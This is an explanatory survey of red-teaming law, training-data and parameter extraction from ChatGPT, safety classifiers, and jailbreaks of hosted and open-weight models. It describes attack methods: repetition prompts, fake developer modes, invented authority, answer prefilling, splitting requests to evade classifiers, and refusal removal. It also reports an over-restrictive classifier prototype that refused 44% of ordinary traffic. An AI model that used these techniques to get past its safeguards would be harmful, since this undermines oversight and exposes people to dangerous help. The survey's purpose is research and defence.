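Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, legally required companies developing the most powerful models to disclose the results of their red-teaming tests, and directed NIST to write rigorous guidelines for the tests (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, *Red Teaming AI*, 2024). The order at first defined these models mainly as those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Until the guidelines existed, a company had to report the relevant tests it had chosen to run. ITPro Today describes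 the order less precisely, as requiring companies to perform red-teaming tests.

The order defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Feffer and colleagues objected that this left open which flaws mattered, who should look for them and what should happen after someone found one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The federal government returned to testing before release with a new executive order in June 2026.

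NIST published its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025, two months after the order was revoked. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge of the model. For generative AI, it separates jailbreaks and other attacks by the user from indirect prompt injection. It also describes defences and their limits. The taxonomy gives developers and regulators common terms for describing attacks, but it is guidance and does not require testing.

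The only one of these testing duties still legally binding in late 2026 is in the European Union's AI Act, which EU governments gave final approval in May 2024. The duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks they find. Singh and colleagues note that providers must also disclose the measures they have put in place for this testing.

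The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce it with fines from 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the requirements.

The Act goes further than the American order did because it requires providers to carry out the tests and act on the results. But it sets no maximum attack success rate, and a fixed figure would mean little while the result depends so heavily on who attacks and for how long. Cattell preferred the American approach to regulating critical medical devices. By his account, the law requires only "best efforts" from manufacturers before release but sets detailed requirements for handling the flaws that outsiders report afterwards.

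## Extracting training data and hidden parameters from ChatGPT, 2023–2024

In 2023 and 2024, two teams with several members in common used ordinary paid access to recover information that OpenAI kept secret. One got ChatGPT to reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The other worked out an undisclosed internal dimension of five OpenAI models and largely reconstructed the final layer of two of them.

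### How models memorise text

Pretraining mostly teaches a model general patterns, such as grammar. But if a passage appears hundreds of times in the training data, the model can learn to predict each word of it with near certainty. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes memorisation as a model assigning unusually high probability to particular sequences from its training data.

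Small differences in a model's certainty about each token greatly change its chance of reproducing a long passage. A model that gives each correct next token a 99% chance will reproduce a 50-token passage about 60% of the time. At 50% per token, which is still a good guess, it will do so about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists larger models, longer prompts, and duplicated or rare text as conditions that increase measured memorisation. A model can correctly produce rare text such as a random web address only by memorising it, because it cannot predict the address from general knowledge.

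Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, in which the model reproduces the text. Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction, and to rule out coincidence they require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose this length after comparing new articles with older training data. They found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens and doubled that figure to be safe.

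A prompt that tests for memorisation must not reveal the text being tested for, because a chatbot told to repeat a famous sentence will do so whether or not it has memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that capable models copy text that was not in their training data about as reliably as text that was, so a test needs both kinds of text for comparison.

Nasr and colleagues distinguished two ways to measure memorisation. Gen(p) is the model's output on a prompt p, and x is a passage from the training data.

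- x is *discoverable* if Gen(p) = x when p is the text that came just before x in the training data.
- x is *extractable* if an attacker without the training data can find any prompt p for which Gen(p) = x.

Earlier researchers had found about 1% of the training data discoverable in many models, but the best-known extraction attack, on GPT-2, had confirmed only about 600 passages. The attack may have been weak, or the researchers may have missed most of its successes because they had to check each output by hand with a web search. Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on nine open models with public training data, so a program could check the outputs. They recovered between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from a billion tokens of output per model, which showed that the original attack had worked far better than manual checking could confirm.

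### Ten thousand passages for $200

OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, built a substitute. They combined four large public collections of training text, mostly from the web, into a nine-terabyte corpus. They then indexed every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that followed it, so that a program could look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. If 50 tokens of ChatGPT's output appeared word for word in the corpus, the model had almost certainly memorised them.

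ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version, at first seemed to reveal very little of its training data. Under the standard attack, copied passages made up only 0.02% of its output, the lowest rate of any model compared. The rate was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model not trained for conversation.

The researchers then found a repetitive kind of prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style. Much of the resulting output was nonsense, but some of it was training text. The copying rate rose about 150-fold, which implies that roughly 3% of the output was copied. In the strongest configuration, the rate exceeded 5%, according to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

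The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data for $200 in fees. These included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code, a bitcoin address and the abstract of a scientific paper. The longest passage, from a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as a phone number or an email address.

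How much ChatGPT had memorised in total is much less certain. A statistical estimate based on how often passages recurred gave at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. The team thought the true number was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but this assumes that ChatGPT would behave like one particular open model if queried many more times.

Checking outputs against the corpus also missed some copying. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150, compared with 70 in the corpus. The personal details confirmed as copied had therefore appeared on a web page at some point. Neither method could confirm copying of text that had never been public, so the test would not have revealed whether OpenAI had also trained the model on private text.

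### Why safety training hid the memorisation

Chat training makes the standard extraction attack harder in two ways. A pretrained model given the start of a passage continues it, but a chat model treats it as a message and replies. Developers may also train the model to refuse requests for training data, as OpenAI reported doing with GPT-4.

To test whether this training had removed any memorised text, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had revealed. They gave the model the beginning of each and checked whether it could supply the last 50 tokens. ChatGPT did so for only 3.5% of the passages, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

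ChatGPT had already produced every one of these passages under attack, so it still had them memorized when it failed to complete them, and safety training had only hidden them. The related model's higher score also suggests that the text came from shared pretraining and survived the later training, which is plausible because developers usually spend far longer on pretraining than on fine-tuning.

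A developer relying on the standard tests would therefore have judged ChatGPT the most private model in the study, although it was the least private. The team recommended testing the pretrained model, the chat model and the complete product, since each can hide or add weaknesses.

ChatGPT's millions of users had not exposed the problem either. Several people had noticed the strange behaviour in August 2023, but apparently none realised that the output was training data. Users can easily spot an offensive reply but are much less likely to recognise a paragraph copied from an obscure website.

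The researchers could only guess why the prompt worked. During pretraining, developers join many documents with a marker between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. Repetition may have an effect similar to the marker's, making the model behave as if a new document had begun. In tests on an open Llama model, the internal signals did come to resemble those at the start of a document, but the model did not reveal training data.

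### Telling OpenAI, and what it changed

One of the researchers noticed the behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. The team recognised the output as training data on 31 July, sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August, and published on 28 November, after the customary 90-day wait. Within a week, 404 Media (2023) reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as violations of its terms of service.

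OpenAI had also begun to filter the prompts, but only narrowly. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe in *Bye Bye Bye* how their team at Dropbox got past the filter with a slightly different form of repetition. GPT-3.5 produced text from software documentation, and GPT-4 produced part of the Book of Genesis. The matching stretches they list from the documentation are 11 to 43 tokens long, below the usual standard, and the Bible is among the most copied texts in the world. Still, OpenAI confirmed that both were training-data extraction. Dropbox reported them on 24 January 2024, and five days later OpenAI was blocking the new form as well.

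*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* had predicted this kind of gap. It distinguished the exploit, a prompt that a filter could block, from the underlying vulnerability, which was that ChatGPT had memorised the text and could be made to stop following its chat training. Researchers working with Javier Rando later confirmed this by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for customers and recovering pieces of New York Times articles. Cooper connects these experiments with *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the original study.

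### Finding a hidden dimension from a model's scores

OpenAI also kept the size and internal design of its recent models secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, March 2024) showed that some of this information could be calculated from the models' outputs.

Just before it chooses a token, a language model has condensed the text so far into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. It multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a standard formula then converts the scores to probabilities:

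z = W h.

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. The first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a d between 4,096 and 8,192. The list of scores is therefore much longer than the list of d numbers that determines it.

Suppose d is 2 and the vocabulary consists of "lamp", "river", "seven" and "green". Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, −1). The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns:

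| Token | Row of W (secret) | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| river | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| seven | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| green | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For example, the score of "green" on prompt A is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Columns A and B are not multiples of each other, so the scores vary in at least two dimensions. Column C equals A minus B, so it adds no new dimension. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The attacker therefore counts two dimensions and learns that d is 2. If d had been 3, a third prompt would almost certainly have added a new dimension.

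The same argument works at any size. If the score vectors from n prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, and their hidden vectors are the columns of a matrix H, then Q = W H. The rank of Q, its number of linearly independent columns, therefore cannot exceed d. It normally reaches d once the attacker has used at least d varied prompts.

With real models, rounding errors make every new column look slightly independent. The attacker therefore measures how much the scores vary in each dimension and looks for a sudden drop. For five of six open models, this method estimated the number of dimensions to within one of the true number. For the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively left 11 dimensions unused.

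The attacker can also recover most of W from the scores. In the example, columns A and B together equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix of their hidden vectors. The attacker does not know that matrix, so he recovers W with its columns mixed together.

### Which models and companies were affected

No commercial service gave customers the full list of scores. However, OpenAI and Google let them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones. By combining the two features over many queries, an attacker could reconstruct the whole list. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try this on five models:

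| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Recovering the matrices of both Ada and Babbage cost less than $20. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. To protect the security of the other three models, the team did not recover their matrices. It also kept the dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models secret at OpenAI's request.

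This secrecy achieved little, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness. In the same month, they published an estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

The attack did little immediate damage. The hidden dimension gives competitors a clue to a model's total size, but the final matrix is only a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because the calculations there are not linear and the argument about dimensions does not apply. The attack mattered more because it was the first to extract any precise information about the parameters of a deployed commercial language model. The paper won a best paper award at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language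 Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

The team had known the basic method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several that were not. They again waited 90 days before publishing, and deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models. Google changed its service first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that used the two features together, which made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the scores, so its models were not vulnerable.

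Other features have since exposed secret information. In August 2026, Willison described research that recovered models' hidden reasoning through the paid services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Research on products that keep changing

Outsiders cannot simply repeat either experiment, because OpenAI changed the products in response. This is a drawback of responsible disclosure, which works best when the company removes the behaviour the researchers measured. Results on closed models are also generally hard to reproduce.

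These two findings are easier to trust than most because people could check them without repeating the attack. A reported jailbreak success rate, by comparison, can't be checked once the model has changed. Nasr and colleagues published the 100 longest passages they extracted, and anyone can search for them on the web. OpenAI, which had no reason to exaggerate the leak, confirmed the hidden dimensions.

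Finlayson and colleagues suggested that the leak of model scores could help outside researchers. The possible score vectors form a kind of fingerprint that changes when the developer alters the model even slightly, so customers could use it to detect unannounced updates. Finlayson's team therefore hoped companies would keep the feature and treat it as a way to earn trust. Google and OpenAI restricted it, which protected their secrets but made such updates harder to detect.

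### Memorisation in newer models

Extraction has since reached whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, choosing a short window because such products change. They supplied only the opening of each book and had the model continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched almost exactly and came in the right order. Their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel were:

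| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures do not rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows that its safeguards worked better here, but not that it had memorised less. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. Most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, although Claude reproduced four books almost completely. As a control, the team tried a novel published after the models' training, and the attack failed at the first step on all four models.

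The researchers told the companies about the method on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. By the end of November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product. On 9 December the method still worked on some of the other systems. The four models are old by late 2026 standards, so the results do not show what current models would reveal. But *Beyond Disclosure*, from November 2026, notes that researchers increasingly see memorisation as inherent in large models rather than an accident of training.

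Such measurements now matter in court. Ahmed and colleagues point out that judges in two American copyright cases found that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs. A German court held that memorised text inside a model can itself infringe copyright, though that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

Prospective plaintiffs have therefore taken an interest in a more dramatic result from another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, a co-author of several of the extraction studies above, rejects that figure. The figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages the model was supposed to recall. A capable model could produce many such matches by chance or by rearranging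 the summary. The paper did not test the models on books published after their training, which would have shown how often this happens.

The objection is convincing, because one of the paper's own control experiments scored 19.4%, which the paper calls "near-zero extraction". But it applies to the headline percentage, not to the longest matches, one of which was about 460 words long. Cooper in fact thinks it is very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorisation in leading models.

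## Safety classifiers on hosted models and the weaker protection of open-weight models, 2025–2026

Safety training requires one model both to answer questions and to recognise the ones it should refuse, and many of the jailbreaks of 2023 exploited the conflict between these two tasks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can hand part of the second task to a safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Early classifiers were weak, and Kolter's team got past Meta's Llama Guard on the day of its release. In January 2025 Anthropic published a stronger design. By 2026 experts needed many hours to break the best-defended hosted models, while models that anyone could download had gained much less protection.

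### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks only for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a novice trying to make such a weapon would need correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions. A jailbreak that worked once or twice would therefore be of little use, but one that worked every time would in effect remove the model's safeguards.

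The design starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medicines, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted topics, a classifier could easily learn to block chemistry in general. The developers then turn the list into a working filter:

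1. A language model without safety training writes questions on every topic in the list, and answers to them.
2. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks.
3. The developers add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers on the whole collection.
4. When a customer uses the chatbot, the input classifier reads the message and the output classifier reads the reply.

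If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

The output classifier cannot wait for the end of a reply, because users see the text as the model produces it. After each token t, it therefore estimates

p(the whole reply is harmful | the first t tokens),

and the software stops the reply as soon as this estimate passes a set threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but also cuts off more innocent answers.

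### The expert red teaming

Before publishing, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, helped run the programme. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and participants' reports that the attackers spent about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

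Every participant had the same ten questions about weapons and looked for a single jailbreak that would get them all answered. A successful report could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic gave the attackers help that a criminal would lack by describing the system's architecture and usually telling them which of their first answers had passed. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points for that question, and an answer passed if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unprotected model would give.

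None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, but a software fault had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

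Many of the better results came from exploiting the way answers were graded. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others got very long answers that earned points for their length. To measure each layer's effect, the researchers replayed a tenth of the attackers' prompts against different versions of the system. With safety training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Safety training made little difference, since a model without it answered only 16% of these prompts well enough, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much.

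Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. They assumed a 60% chance, their best participant's rate, of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long scientific process. The chance of getting detailed answers for all steps of a ten-step process would then be 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). They offered this model, in which the steps are independent, only as an illustration. A real attacker could try a second jailbreak on a missing step or look it up elsewhere.

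A bigger limitation is that the prototype was too restrictive to sell, because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that refuses that much will block many attacks even if it is poor at recognizing them.

### A usable version and the public challenge

Anthropic then made the system acceptable to customers by basing the classifiers on a smaller model, lengthening the list of permitted topics and resetting the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on Claude's traffic by 0.38 percentage points compared with the same model without classifiers, and used 23.7% more computing power. The increase in refusals was more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

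Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a web summary of the work, describes an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, some of them designed to evade classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers had set aside prompts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data, so the test measured more than memorization. But the prompts were fixed, so the test didn't show how the classifiers would perform against a real attacker, who will change a blocked prompt and try again.

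HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with a question the model was not supposed to answer. Anthropic wanted a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would beat all eight levels. On 9 February Jan Leike, who led safety research at the company, announced that someone had passed every level, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. The Decoder (2025) reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by then.

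Four of the 339 participants in Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge passed all eight levels, according to Learn Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, an online summary of the results. One of the four used what Anthropic judged to be a true universal jailbreak. The winners shared $55,000. Their techniques included ciphers, role play and swapping keywords, all familiar since 2023.

A few hundred motivated people attacked the version that refused few ordinary requests, and it was broken in less than eight days. Breaking it took far more effort than creating DAN, which had taken one student about an hour and a half.

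### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that Anthropic found by continuing to attack its own system. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through harmless material for the model to reassemble, so that each piece passed the input classifier. An attacker could also set up a code for the model to use in its reply, which then looked harmless to the output classifier. Both attacks worked because each classifier checked only one side of the conversation.

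Such tricks have a drawback for the attacker, because a model reasons less well when it also has to decode and encode text. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack of this kind and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found little reassurance in the average drop, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that someone could find a third that lowered the score even less.

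They replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed only suspicious conversations to the better one. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a very simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway as it writes. If a is the list of the model's internal activations at some token, the probe calculates

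p(harmful) = σ(w·a + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers put the cost of a probe at about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. One odd word can produce a spike in the probe's score, so they trained it on an average over 16 tokens.

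About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second check, which combines the scores of the probe and a separate classifier with nearly equal weight. This pair works better than two separate classifiers because a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes.

Paid testers attacked each version with eight questions about weapons. A break counted as serious if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

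| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious breaks | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 breaks of the old design were universal, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

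The new classifiers clearly need less computation than the old design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation for Claude Opus 4. It also reports 87% fewer refusals, which is correct relative to the early 2025 refusal rate of 0.38%, but the reduction is about a third relative to the 0.073% rate of Anthropic's more recent version of the old design.

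The gain in robustness is less certain because serious breaks were so rare. If the final system were no better than the exchange classifier, testers would have found an average of 1.75 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts, with a nearly even chance of finding one or none. At the older design's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7, with about a one in eight chance of finding one or none. These estimates also assume that the testers' skill and the difficulty of the questions stayed the same, but the researchers changed both the questions and the rewards during testing.

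According to a footnote in the paper, the paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier sequence, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may therefore have similar weaknesses that testers did not find in 1,736 hours of testing.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

Most defences are tested less than this. In October 2025, 14 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested a dozen well-known defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). The paper reports that developers usually tested their defences against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or against a general-purpose attack such as GCG that was not adapted to the defence. Researchers working on image models had learned a decade earlier not to trust such tests.

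The team chose four types of defence. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model on known attacks, some place a filter before or after the model, and some rely on a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. For each defence, the researchers picked the adaptive attack that seemed most promising and used as much computing power as the attack needed. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

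The new attacks defeated all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. On a selected group of tasks, the best automated method succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12 defences, so it is unclear how far the results apply to layered commercial systems. Four of the defences were filters, and three of those were small classifiers much simpler than Anthropic's. The fourth was a commercial product, Google's Model Armor, and attacks bypassed it more than 90% of the time. In the automated attacks on filters, the attacker could see how confident the filter was about each attempt. A customer of a hosted chatbot normally sees only that the reply was blocked, and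 the company can close the account if it notices thousands of suspicious attempts. Most of the filter tests also concerned prompt injection, where a single unauthorised action counts as success. Anthropic was trying to stop attackers from getting a long series of detailed answers, which is harder to achieve.

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept succeeding when they combined several filters, and conclude that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers but do not solve the problem. Their argument applies to any layered system. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual case for layers, that if one safeguard fails another may still work. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but an adaptive attacker looks for the inputs that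 both miss.

The criticism by Nasr and colleagues applies to Anthropic's drop from 86% to 4.4%, which was measured on a fixed set of prompts. It hardly applies to the red teaming, in which people who knew the design adapted their attacks for thousands of hours, because that is almost exactly the kind of test they recommend. The evidence supports the claim that good classifiers make a universal jailbreak slow and laborious to find.

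### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has tried to measure directly how much effort a jailbreak takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked across requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times as much effort. The institute attributed the increase to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

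This is the clearest sign of progress in the period, though it rests on two systems and one topic, biology, which the companies defend more heavily than almost anything else. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk given the same month, reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Its figures do not show whether a novice could have used the answers.

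More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition, differences in the models' scientific ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success rates. The institute thought robustness depended mostly on how much work a company put into its safeguards.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost in July 2026 of reliably jailbreaking four hosted models to obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. Strong defences on one product do limited good while an equally capable one is easy to attack, because someone who wants dangerous help can choose which model to use.

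### Why a downloaded model is harder to protect

Anthropic's classifiers work because customers can use the model only through the company's computers, where every reply passes through its filters. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer or a rented one. The developer can supply a classifier with the model, but the user decides whether to switch it on. The developer also can't see the conversations, ban anyone or fix copies that people already have.

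Safety training is stored in a model's parameters, so it remains when the model is released with open weights. But anyone who has the parameters can train the model further, and a little training on examples of compliance can undo its tendency to refuse. Unlearning can also be reversed, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this took fewer than 100 training examples.

Someone with the weights can also remove refusals without retraining, by editing the model to suppress the refusal direction, which Ball and colleagues had used to study suffixes. People call the result an "abliterated" model. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, treats such models as a problem of terrorist misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators are already the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse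 material.

Customers can also undo a hosted model's safety training if the company lets them fine-tune it. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI found that this still worked on the newest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as on an open model from DeepSeek. However, a host can inspect the customer's training data, keep its filters running on the altered model or withdraw the service, whereas a developer can do none of these once the weights are public.

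### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

An attacker may not need to alter an open-weight model to get harmful help from it. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded on between 98% and 100% of requests in every area.

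The most successful of the three relied on pretending that the model was in an unrestricted test mode for developers, an idea that ChatGPT users had tried in early 2023. Someone had already posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged. The researchers estimated that using it takes about 15 minutes. The second relied on an invented user with special authority and took about 45 minutes to develop. The third relied on an invented safety check that the request had already passed and took about 150 minutes. FAR.AI's staff are experts, but none of this required knowledge of machine learning.

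The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. By comparison, the attacks that hid a conversation from Anthropic's older classifiers lowered Claude's score on science questions by between a third and more than half.

Open weights are only partly to blame for this. Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own paid service, where the company could have screened every message and blocked a jailbreak that was already public. The result shows weak safety training and little effective screening by the host. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that open-weight models took about as long to break as the less well-defended hosted ones. Because the weights are public, DeepSeek can fix its own service but not the copies people have downloaded, which will always accept the old jailbreak.

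In November 2026 FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newly released open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the testers started its answers with the same short text each time. Wei and colleagues had described this weakness to agreeable openings in 2023. A host can prevent customers from writing the start of a reply, but anyone running a downloaded model can write any part of the text, including the model's reply.

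Both pairs of figures show how misleading it can be to test a model only with direct requests. A buyer or regulator who did so would have thought these models almost perfectly safe.

### Taking hacking out of the training data

If nobody can enforce a filter or a refusal on a downloaded model, the remaining option is to release a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company removed cyberattack-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

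The company had reason to worry about its models' safeguards, because after the American and British governments tested the previous model, Kimi K3, NIST reported that it would help develop working cyberattacks. Its ability was limited, though. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Moonshot's effort to cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a modest effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

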